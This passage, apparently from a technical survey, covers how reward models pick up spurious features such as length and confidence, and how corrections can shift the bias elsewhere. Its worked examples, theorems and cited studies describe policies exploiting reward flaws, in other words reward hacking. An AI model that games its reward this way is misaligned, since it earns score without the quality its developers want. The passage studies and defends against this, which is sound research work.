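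Pooling different prompts can also mislead. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a simple question, giving 5 to a 20-word answer and 4 to a 40-word answer. For a difficult question, it gives 9 to a 200-word answer and 8 to a 240-word answer. Length and score have a correlation of 0.92 across all four answers, but the shorter answer to each question scores higher. A policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so it can exploit only the relationship within prompts. To measure that relationship, testers can subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the features before running the regression.

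In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a published length correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models then tended to give shorter responses higher scores.

### Rewriting one attribute

Regression cannot separate a feature from unlisted properties that vary with it. A more direct test changes one attribute of a response and scores it again. If y(1) and y(0) are versions of a response with and without the attribute, its average effect on the score is

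E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))].

Testers usually ask a language model to write the missing version, but the model may change things other than the attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this by having the model rewrite twice, first reversing the attribute and then restoring it. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original.

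Reber and colleagues compared single and double rewrites on film reviews, estimating how much an initial vowel changed a review's score. It should have no effect. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the initial vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. As more typos were added, the estimate from single rewrites and the plain difference in average scores both moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

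The proof that this method is unbiased assumes that unintended changes have the same distribution in both directions, and that their effect on the score is additive with that of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length. If the language model adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the errors do not cancel, and the estimate includes the effect of the facts.

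The double-rewrite method found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models of the time than comparing average scores did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. That cannot be true of every reward model, because Fein and colleagues also changed length directly, by padding correct answers, and found strong preferences both for and against the padded versions.

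*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model still ranks two responses the same way after edits that should not change the ranking. It applies 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra spaces around punctuation and shortened variable names in code. Few edits leave quality exactly unchanged. For instance, putting quotation marks around an answer makes its style slightly worse, which could justify a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore usually edited both responses in the same way and checked whether the reward model still scored the better one higher.

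In RewardBench's mathematics section, every chosen response puts the final answer in a box, and every rejected response puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from recognising the format.

An edit can also lower the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response, for example from 0.88 to 0.62, without changing the ranking. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for such losses in four steps:

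1. For each pair, they subtract the probability after the edit from the probability before it.
2. They divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives the size of the effect.
3. They flip the signs of the differences at random, many times, and count how often the resulting test statistic is at least as large as the real one. If this happens c times in B trials, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).
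4. They report a weakness only if the p-value is low and the effect exceeds a margin chosen in advance.

The audit covers ten kinds of edit. If Zang and colleagues tested each separately at the 5% level and the tests were independent, a reward model with no weakness would have up to a 40% chance of failing at least one. They therefore adjust the p-values to limit the share of false alarms.

### Searching for unknown biases

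Rewriting can test only for features that somebody has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search for others by having a language model run an evolutionary method, which keeps the most promising candidates from each round and varies them to produce the next.

Another approach finds candidate features in the data. Verhoeven and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the differences between the internal states for the two responses in each pair and gave it 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair. GPT-5 read the pairs that activated each feature most and described the feature in words. A smaller model then labelled other pairs using only these descriptions, and the researchers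 kept a description only if the resulting labels matched the feature's activity.

In PRISM, this method linked memorisation to very short chosen responses, which agrees with the results on length. It found much less in Community, where the two responses in a pair come from the same language model and differ only subtly. Candidates from either search still need a controlled test, because a description may match a feature's activity without identifying what the reward model responds to. Even a confirmed effect on the score does not show that the feature is spurious, since the true reward may depend on it too.

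### Features inside the reward model

Researchers can also look for spurious features in a reward model's internal state. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) edits pairs of responses without changing their meaning until the reward model reverses its preference. One such edit adds a warning to the better response and adds a sentence to the worse one calling it helpful and safe. The paper measures each internal feature's gap between the two responses before and after the edit, and calls the feature unstable if the average gap changes by more than a set amount. A sparse autoencoder separated edited from unedited pairs much more clearly than the raw internal state did.

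Testing whether a feature is stable under paraphrasing can miss length bias. A paraphrase that preserves the length of both responses leaves a length feature unchanged, so the feature counts as stable even if the reward model relies on it too much.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct reward scores from a trained policy without needing its original reward model. They collect responses from the language model before and after RLHF and train a new reward network to recognise which came from the trained version. This works because the exact solution for the optimised policy expresses the score through the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. A sparse autoencoder then splits each reconstructed score into contributions from separate features.

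Beigi and colleagues use known examples of reward hacking to find features that the policy exploits. Suppose a feature normally contributes 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 on average in the hacked examples. They would flag it, because it is three standard deviations above normal and their threshold is two. They report that the flagged features detect hacked responses with a precision of over 90%. Somebody must already have recognised the hacking, so the method is better suited to explaining a known problem than to finding a new one. It also has the identifiability problem, since several rewards can lead to the same policy.

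### Training that builds in the separation

Some training methods penalise reliance only on spurious features that developers name in advance. The methods below also try to cover unnamed features, and each relies on an assumption instead of a list of features.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, which assumes that paraphrasing does not change quality. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, this training reduced the drop in accuracy caused by edits from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7. It also helped with kinds of edit that were not used in training. However, accuracy on the original safety questions fell from 84.6% to 78.9%, and on the edited ones from 75.3% to 73.1%, so a smaller drop from editing does not always mean a better reward model.

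RRM, a method by Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues (2025), adds training pairs that include responses written for other prompts. It labels a response written for the current prompt as better than one written for another prompt, regardless of length or formatting, so those features do not help to predict these labels. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee depends on this labelling rule as well as on faithfulness and an assumed causal graph. The rule can fail when a response suits many prompts. For example, a polite refusal written for one dangerous request may be the best answer to another.

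Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model to list the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These rewrites also change other properties, since an answer with more facts is usually longer. To stop the reward model from rewarding the extra length, Srivastava and colleagues also show it the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them as tied. The loss for a tied pair with a score difference of Δ is

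−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability for that difference.

The loss on a pair labelled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Labelling two irrelevant answers as a tie treats them as equally bad, which is questionable if one of them contains dangerous instructions.

Srivastava and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one. The second assumption fails when adding facts also makes a response longer. The method relies on tied pairs to handle that case, which the theorem does not cover.

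Using Gemma 2 9B and a reward model that compares two responses directly, the method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. With Bradley–Terry scores, its lead over RRM shrank to 2 percentage points, and RRM did better on the difficult chat questions. In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred the new reward model's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 21.9%. The rest were ties.

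The gains persisted when a smaller language model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the attributes and wrote the new versions. The method still depends on the right list of attributes. If the language model lists thoroughness and treats longer answers as more thorough, the rewritten pairs will teach the reward model to prefer them.

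## What can happen when one bias is removed from a reward model?

After one bias in a reward model is corrected, the policy's true return can rise, fall or stay the same, and other spurious features can become more or less common in its responses. Lamparth and colleagues sort these outcomes into regimes. In their examples, the regime depends mostly on which features occur together in the reference policy's responses, and sometimes on the audit set used to measure the bias.

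### The standard correction

A developer first estimates the reward model's reliance gᵢ on a feature φᵢ by regression. The standard correction then subtracts the feature's estimated contribution from every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ · φᵢ(x, y).

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to an answer's score for each word. Removing this bias lowers a 100-word answer's score from 5 to 4 and a 300-word answer's from 6 to 3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

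On the audit distribution, the correction reduces the reliance on the targeted feature to exactly zero and leaves every other reliance unchanged, because regression weights depend linearly on the scores. Regressing φᵢ on the full list of features gives a weight of 1 for φᵢ itself and 0 for the rest, so subtracting gᵢ · φᵢ from the scores subtracts gᵢ from the weight of φᵢ only. Repeating the regression on the same data will therefore always give this result, whatever the correction does to a policy.

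Published corrections vary this method. Some subtract a fixed penalty per word, some fit a curve instead of a straight line, and some remove a direction from the reward model's internal state. Lamparth and colleagues count any change that brings the model's reliance on the targeted feature closer to zero as a single-feature correction.

### The regimes

The classification compares the optimal policy for the original reward model with the optimal policy for the corrected one, using the same reference policy and β. ΔJ is the change in true return from the first policy to the second. The off-target drift Δj is the corresponding change in the policy's average value of a spurious feature j that the correction did not target.

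| Change in true return | No off-target drift | Off-target drift in at least one feature |
|---|---|---|
| ΔJ > 0 | R0: successful mitigation | R0cont: contaminated success |
| ΔJ = 0 | R3: no effect | R1: bias substitution (neutral) |
| ΔJ < 0 | R2: overcorrection | R1: bias substitution (harmful) |

The main worry is harmful bias substitution, in which the policy loses one source of undeserved reward and exploits another. In one experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened a model's answers but made the model more confident and less accurate. Contaminated success is easier to overlook because a developer who sees the true return rise has little reason to look for drift.

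Lamparth and colleagues' scheme counts only drift in spurious features. If length is listed as a relevant feature, a correction for confidence that makes answers longer shows no drift, even if most of the extra words are padding. Lamparth and colleagues accept that the scheme will therefore miss some cases of substitution.

A general formula shows where these changes come from. Suppose a developer lowers the reward per unit of φᵢ by a small amount δ. In the exact solution, the policy's average of any quantity Q then changes by

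−δ · Cov(φᵢ, Q)/β,

where the covariance describes the policy's responses to the same prompt. If Q is φᵢ itself, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative. The average of the targeted feature therefore falls whenever the measured reliance was positive, in every regime. If Q is another spurious feature, the formula gives the off-target drift, and if Q is the true reward, it gives the change in true return. Removing the reward for length also removes some of the reward for whatever tends to accompany length.

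### Two causes of overcorrection

A correction can lower the true return because it is too strong, or because the feature carried useful information. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting a fraction c of the feature's contribution, for several values of c between 0 and 1. If some value gives a higher true return than no correction, the full correction was too strong.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives three answers with equal probability. Their lengths are 0, 1 and 2 units, and their true rewards, which depend only on content, are 0, 1 and 0.5. The reward model gives 3 points per unit of length, so the scores are 0, 3 and 6. With β = 1, the optimised policy gives the longest answer 95% of the time, for a true return of 0.52. Subtracting the full length contribution makes all three scores equal, and the true return falls to 0.50. Subtracting two-thirds of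 it leaves scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the true return rises to 0.58.

### A worked example

An example with normally distributed features can produce every regime in the table. Each response has three features, which could be length, expressed confidence and correctness. Under the reference policy, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Feature 1 has correlation ρ with feature 2 and σ with feature 3 (σ is not a standard deviation here), and features 2 and 3 are uncorrelated. The true reward is feature 3. The proxy is the sum of all three features, so its reliance on each is 1, and the standard correction for feature 1 leaves the sum of features 2 and 3.

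Let Σ be the matrix of correlations and c the list of weights in a reward, which is (1, 1, 1) for the original proxy and (0, 1, 1) for the corrected one. The reference policy's density is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y), and optimisation multiplies it by exp(cᵀy/β). Completing the square shows that the result is a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix and a mean of Σc/β. With β = 4, the averages are:

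| Feature | Before correction | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (targeted) | (1 + ρ + σ)/4 | (ρ + σ)/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 (spurious) | (1 + ρ)/4 | 1/4 | Δ2 = −ρ/4 |
| 3 (true reward) | (1 + σ)/4 | 1/4 | ΔJ = −σ/4 |

Different correlations then produce different regimes:

| Regime | ρ | σ | Feature 2, before → after | True return, before → after | Δ2 | ΔJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
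| R0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.125 → 0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| R0cont | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0.125 → 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| R1, neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| R1, harmful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0.375 → 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| R2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| R3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

After the correction, the averages of features 2 and 3 are 0.25 in every row. The labels differ only because the policies before the correction differed. When σ is positive, longer answers tend to be more correct, so the length bias had been raising the true return by accident, whereas when σ is negative, the bias had been lowering the true return. Removing a feature that has no effect on the true reward can therefore make the policy worse.

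Even in the harmful outcomes here, the policy has a higher true return than the reference policy, whose true return is zero. These outcomes would not count as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the true return to fall below that of the reference policy.

The overcorrection row also shows a limit of the test with partial corrections. Subtracting a share c changes the true return by −cσ/4, so with σ = 0.5 no partial correction helps. Someone relying on the test might conclude that feature 1 was useful in itself, but the true reward does not depend on it. As Lamparth and colleagues note, the loss comes from the correlation in the reference policy.

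The label "no effect" can also mislead. In the last row, the correction lowers the average of feature 1 from 0.25 to 0 without making the policy worse, and a developer who wanted shorter answers would call this a success. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the KL divergence between the two optimised policies, which shows whether the correction changed the policy.

Four of the six rows require a correlation of exactly zero, which estimates from real samples never give. Lamparth and colleagues therefore treat a change as zero if it lies within a margin, normally the sampling error at a chosen significance level. That margin shrinks as the sample grows. If the standard error of Δ2 is 0.01, the 5% level allows a drift of about 0.02, which corresponds to a correlation of up to 0.08. With 100 times as many responses, the limit is a correlation of 0.008. They also allow a margin based on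 how much drift matters, which seems more useful because drift after almost any correction would be detectable in a large enough sample.

### Does the bias really move to another feature?

"Substitution" suggests that the policy uses a second bias more once the first is gone. In the worked example, this happens only if features 1 and 2 are negatively correlated:

| Correlation ρ | Feature 2 before | Feature 2 after | Δ2 |
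|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | +0.125 |

With ρ = 0.5, long answers tend to be confident, so rewarding length also encouraged confidence. After the correction, the policy's answers are shorter and less confident. With ρ = −0.5, long answers tend to be hedged, so rewarding length suppressed confidence, which rises once that reward is removed. Only the second outcome is substitution in the ordinary sense, but both count as redirection in the taxonomy because its only criterion is that Δ2 differs from zero.

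The reward model does not rely more on feature 2 in either case, since the weight on feature 2 stays at 1. Removing the bias changes how much the reward for feature 1 helps or hinders feature 2.

One remedy would be to count drift only when it goes in the direction the reward model favours. With ρ = 0.5, contaminated success would then become success, neutral substitution would become no effect, and harmful substitution would become overcorrection. But a fall in a spurious feature can also be a problem, such as when a model becomes less confident than its accuracy justifies. It would be safer to keep reporting drift in both directions and include its sign, so that readers can see whether a bias grew or shrank.

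### Comparing policies at the same KL divergence

The comparison so far kept β fixed. The correction usually makes the scores smaller because it removes part of the reward. With the same β, smaller scores mean weaker optimisation. In the harmful row of the example, the KL divergence from the reference policy falls from 0.156 to 0.063, so some of the true return is lost because the policy is optimised less.

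Lamparth and colleagues propose a version of the correction that multiplies the corrected scores by a constant to restore their original root mean square on the audit distribution, but they warn that it can lead to a different regime. If the audit distribution in the example matches the reference policy's responses, this rescaling also restores the KL divergence. The true return and the average of feature 2 after the correction then both become √((3 + 2ρ + 2σ)/2)/4, instead of 1/4.

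| Regime at the same β | Δ2 at the same KL divergence | ΔJ at the same KL divergence | Regime at the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0 | +0.125 | R0 |
| R0cont | −0.069 | +0.181 | R0cont |
| R1, neutral | −0.021 | +0.104 | R0cont |
| R1, harmful | +0.020 | +0.020 | R0cont |
| R2 | +0.104 | −0.021 | R1, harmful |
| R3 | +0.056 | +0.056 | R0cont |

Four of the six labels change. The correction that looked like harmful substitution now slightly improves the true return, while the one that looked like overcorrection now raises feature 2 and counts as harmful substitution. Feature 2 rises in three of the rows because the policy has the same KL budget as before but one fewer feature to optimise. This is closer to the usual idea that removing one bias redirects optimisation towards the others. Both comparisons are valid, but a developer who leaves the training settings alone needs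 the one at the same β, and a developer who retunes β after each change to the reward model needs the one at the same KL divergence.

The correction can also make the scores larger in magnitude. Suppose the reliances on three features are 0.5, 1 and 1, and feature 1 has correlations of ρ = −0.6 and σ = −0.4 with the other two. Feature 1 then partly cancels the others, and removing it raises the mean square of the scores from 1.25 to 2.

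### When the audit set changes the outcome

The standard correction depends on the audit distribution, because the developer measures reliance there. Lamparth and colleagues label a case R4 when two audit distributions lead to corrections in different regimes, even though the reward model, true reward, reference policy and β stay the same. R4 can therefore accompany any of the other labels.

R4 cannot occur in the example above. If the proxy is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features, regression recovers the same weights on any audit set with enough variety. Real reward models are not so simple, so Lamparth and colleagues added a squared term:

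r = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + γφ₁².

The slope of this score in feature 1 is 1 + 2γφ₁. With γ = 1, lengthening an answer raises its score when feature 1 is above −0.5 and lowers it when feature 1 is below −0.5. If an audit set contains mostly short answers, the measured reliance on length can therefore be negative, in which case the standard correction adds a reward for length.

If feature 1 has a mean of m on the audit distribution and the other features have a mean of 0, the measured reliance is

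g₁ = 1 + γ · [2m + (m − m³)s/(1 + m²s)], with s = 1/(1 − ρ² − σ²).

The squared term also spreads out the optimised policy's values of feature 1, raising their variance from 1 to β/(β − 2γ). The two changes that determine the regime become

Δ2 = −g₁ρ/(β − 2γ) and ΔJ = −g₁σ/(β − 2γ).

These formulas reduce to the earlier ones when γ = 0 and g₁ = 1. The general formulas require β > 2γ, since otherwise the squared reward outgrows the KL penalty and no optimal policy exists.

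With γ = 1, β = 4, ρ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, moving the audit mean changes the label:

| Audit mean of feature 1 | Measured reliance | Δ2 | ΔJ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.15 | −0.10 | R1, harmful |
| about −0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | R3 |
| −1.5 | −1.40 | +0.21 | +0.14 | R0cont |

The last row counts as a contaminated success, but the correction raised the policy's average of feature 1, which it was supposed to suppress, by 0.70. The true return rose because feature 1 is positively correlated with feature 3 in the reference policy's responses. The regimes do not depend on how the targeted feature changes, so a developer should report that change as well.

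Part of this sensitivity arises because the regression formula for reliance has no constant term, so a nonzero average score affects the weights. If the developer subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and features before running the regression, the measured reliance becomes 1 + 2γm, and the sign changes at −0.5 instead of −0.35. Audit sets on either side of that value would still lead to opposite corrections.

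Lamparth and colleagues checked the formulas by simulation. In each of eight cases, they generated 100,000 preferences and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model, repeating this with 50 random seeds. All runs gave the predicted regime. With the audit mean at −1.5, for instance, the average Δ2 was 0.2102, against a predicted 0.2099. They also mapped the regimes on an 81 by 81 grid of ρ and σ values. With an audit mean of zero, the regime depended only on the signs of the two correlations, and a larger γ made the changes larger without moving the boundaries between regimes.

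The simulation confirms the algebra, even with sampling noise in the preferences. It does not show how often each regime occurs in practice, because the fitted reward model had exactly the right form and the responses had only three features. The simulation also illustrates the sign problem. Feature 2 fell in all four redirection cases with an audit mean of zero, and rose only in the case where the correction had increased the reward for feature 1.

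Lamparth and colleagues advise looking for R4 by building the correction on at least two quite different audit sets, such as one labelled by people and one by a language model, and comparing the resulting regimes.

### Earlier findings in image classification

Researchers found a similar problem earlier in image classifiers. They call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For instance, a classifier may recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that suppressing one shortcut can increase a classifier's reliance on another, and called this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Two mechanisms can produce this effect, and only one of them makes the classifier give more weight to the remaining shortcut.

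Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed how removing one spurious feature can increase a model's weight on another. They considered a linear model with one training example, whose target is 2. One useful feature and two spurious ones all equal 1 in that example, so any three weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 2/3 each. Removing one spurious feature and retraining raises the two remaining weights to 1. Part of the removed feature's weight has shifted to the other spurious feature, a substitution that makes the model more sensitive to it.

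Khani and Liang found a small effect of the same kind in photographs of celebrities. A neural network had to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious features were hair colour and earrings. They measured ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if it stays correct under any change to the earrings feature. With both spurious features available, ordinary accuracy was 83.9% and robust accuracy was 68.5%. Removing hair colour lowered them to 83.5% and 66.7%, so the gap widened from 15.4 to 16.8 percentage points. For people who wore earrings but no lipstick, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

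When developers fix a bias by changing the data and retraining the reward model, the model can shift weight to other features. The standard correction cannot cause this shift, because it subtracts a term from a finished reward model and leaves the other weights alone.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how the Whac-a-Mole effect can occur even if the weights on other features don't change. The paper studies classifiers trained on edited images, in which one shortcut varies at random and so stops predicting the label. In a simple linear model, the classifier gets an image right if the useful evidence, plus the shortcuts that point to the correct label, outweighs the shortcuts that point to the wrong one. Suppose the useful evidence has a strength of 1 and two shortcuts, background and watermark, have a strength of 2 each. An image with a misleading background and a helpful watermark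 scores 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the classifier gets it right. If training neutralises the watermark, the same image scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the classifier gets it wrong, because the watermark no longer offsets the background, whose weight is unchanged.

This resembles the rows of the worked example with a positive σ, where the length bias happened to support the true reward. In this model, neutralising another shortcut can reduce accuracy on some groups of images, but never on the worst group, where both shortcuts mislead. For those images, the total improves from 1 − 4 = −3 to 1 − 2 = −1.

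Alavi tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Shortcuts neutralised | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
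| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The loss can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts added to pictures of cats and dogs, neutralising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. A common remedy, which gives extra weight to images an earlier classifier got wrong and does not edit them, can also favour one group over another. On a set of car photographs, it closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the gap caused by misleading objects next to the car to 16.4 percentage points.

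The researchers could detect the damage in these experiments because they knew every shortcut and had test images for each combination. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that tests for known shortcuts cannot show whether a classifier has switched to unknown ones. Reward models add a further difficulty because correcting one changes the responses that the trained policy produces, whereas an image classifier does not affect which photographs it receives.

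## Why can a fixed test set fail to tell these outcomes apart?

The effect of a correction depends on which features occur together in the reference policy's responses. A fixed test set contains no information about those responses unless the testers sampled it from that policy. Lamparth and colleagues formalised this observation as a theorem that covers every score a tester could calculate from a fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true reward of each response.

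### The insufficiency theorem

Write r for the reward model's original score, r′ for the corrected score, R for the true reward and φ₁ to φ_K for the listed features. An audit score B is any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of

(r, r′, R, φ₁, …, φ_K)

on the audit distribution. This covers pairwise accuracy, accuracy within a given style, calibration, correlation with the true reward, and the regression weights that measure reliance. It also covers the headline results of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and the EPIC and STARC distances if testers calculate them on the audit distribution. Ordinary benchmarks have labels but not R itself, so including R makes the negative result stronger.

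The theorem states that, for any β > 0, there are an audit distribution, a true reward, a reward model, a correction and four reference policies such that

- every audit score B has the same value for all four reference policies, and
- the same correction is a success (R0) with one of them, a contaminated success (R0cont) with another, a harmful substitution (R1) with another and an overcorrection (R2) with the remaining one.

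### The proof

The proof reuses the example with three normally distributed features, which could be length, expressed confidence and correctness. The true reward is R = φ₃ and the proxy is r = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. The audit distribution is now separate from the reference policy, and its three features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Regression gives a reliance of 1 on each feature, so correcting for length leaves r′ = φ₂ + φ₃.

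As before, ρ and σ are the correlations of length with confidence and with correctness in the reference policy's responses, and the correction changes average confidence by Δ2 = −ρ/β and the true return by ΔJ = −σ/β. Lamparth and colleagues chose these four pairs, where δ is any number between 0 and 1/2:

| ρ | σ | Δ2 | ΔJ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/(2β) | R0 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) | R0cont |
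| 1/2 | δ | −1/(2β) | −δ/β | R1, harmful |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/(2β) | R2 |

The rewards, features and audit distribution are the same in every row, so each audit score is too. On the audit distribution, r has a correlation of 0.58 with R and, by the arcsine formula for normal scores, a pairwise accuracy of 69.6%. The corrected score has a correlation of 0.71 and an accuracy of 75.0%, and the correction reduces the EPIC distance from the true reward from 0.46 to 0.38. A tester would report this improvement in all four cases, but the true return rises in two and falls in two. The regret bounds that come with distances such as EPIC still hold, but they are too loose to determine the sign of ΔJ.

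A larger test set would not help, because the theorem already assumes the tester knows the whole audit distribution. Adding a group of sycophantic answers or asking for the best of four responses instead of two only produces a different audit distribution.

If ρ and σ are both zero, the reference policy has the same distribution as the audit set, and the correction still lowers average length by 1/β without changing average confidence or the true return (R3). A tester who assumed that the reference policy's responses resembled the audit set would predict this outcome in all four cases and be wrong each time.

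### Rankings ignore the size of the scores

Pairwise accuracy can also miss differences in the scale of the scores that affect the policy, even when the reference policy never changes. Multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves all rankings unchanged but, as noted earlier, has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by that constant.

Suppose the reference policy answers correctly with probability 0.2 and incorrectly with probability 0.8. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and β is 0.5.

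| Scores (correct, incorrect) | Pairwise accuracy | β with the same effect on scores of 1 and 0 | True return after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2, 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.93 |

Larger scores help here because the reward model ranks the answers correctly. If it scored the incorrect answer 1 point higher than the correct one, optimisation would lower the true return to 0.03, and doubling the scores would lower it to 0.005.

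Corrections usually change the size of the scores. In the proof's example, the root mean square of the scores on the audit distribution falls from √3 to √2, which by itself acts like raising β by 22%. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 compares the margin between correct and incorrect answers with the spread among correct ones, and it would not detect this change because both shrink together. Testers can detect it without the policy's responses by reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, or by checking the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. In the table, those probabilities are 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88 for the same pair.

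Some optimisers are also unaffected. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and GRPO's normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*). In a group of four answers with one correct, the correct answer gets a normalised score of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the reward model gave the correct answer 1 point or 2. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a calibrated reward that stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores.

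*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO loses this protection when developers add several rewards together, such as a reward model score and a separate length penalty. Doubling the score but not the penalty halves the penalty's relative weight, and normalising the total afterwards cannot restore it.

### How much the theorem proves

Lamparth and colleagues proved that such cases exist but did not show how often they occur. The proof is short because the outcome depends on the reference policy and the audit scores do not. The result is more than a formality because this dependence is large enough to reverse the sign of ΔJ. The exact labels are more fragile, because two of the four rows need ρ to be exactly zero. Any small correlation would turn the success into a contaminated success and the overcorrection into a harmful substitution.

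The theorem also varies the reference policy, which a developer normally knows. A developer who has chosen one can sample its responses and, without labels, measure how length varies with confidence. Measuring how length varies with correctness requires labels, but only for those samples. The result is more worrying when one team tests a correction once and other developers then apply it to different language models.

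For DPO, the proof covers corrections applied to the implicit reward of a trained policy. That reward differs from an explicit score only by a constant for each prompt, so comparing responses to the same prompt cannot separate the four cases. Other DPO corrections change the loss or the preference data and retrain the policy. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same problem with these corrections but did not construct an example.

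### Estimating the outcome from reference samples

All four reference policies in the proof differ from the audit distribution. If testers instead draw the audit responses from the reference policy and know β, they can estimate the missing quantities without training anything. For n responses y₁ to y_n to one prompt, the estimated true return of the policy optimised for r is

Σ exp(r(yᵢ)/β) · R(yᵢ) / Σ exp(r(yᵢ)/β).

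The weights turn a sample from the reference policy into an approximate sample from the exact solution. Repeating the calculation with r′ and subtracting gives ΔJ, and replacing R with a feature φⱼ gives Δj. Testers then average the results over prompts. The calculation is consistent with the theorem because it uses β and the source of the responses, neither of which is contained in an audit score.

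The method fails when the optimised policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which is also when error-regret mismatch occurs. In the earlier four-response example, the reference policy gives the worst response, D, one time in a thousand, and the policy optimised at β = 0.5 gives it 98% of the time. A sample of 500 responses from the reference policy has a 61% chance of containing no D, in which case the estimated true return is about 0.91. If D appears once, its weight of exp(12) dominates the estimate, which drops to −1.96, close to the correct value of −1.93.

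Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that such estimates need roughly exp(KL) samples, provided that the logarithm of the ratio between the target distribution and the one that supplies the samples does not vary too much. KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the supplying one. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the optimised policy's responses, so a typical response from that policy is about exp(KL) times as likely under it as under the reference policy. A much smaller sample from the reference policy will probably miss such responses. For the four-response example, the divergence is 6.6 and the required sample is about 760. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) still uses exp(KL) as the critical sample size for estimating rare events.

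For best-of-N, the usual formula for the KL divergence gives an exp(KL) of about N/e, so evaluating best-of-1,000 takes only a few hundred samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning often moves a policy much further. A divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 samples per prompt, and a divergence of 20 requires about 490 million.

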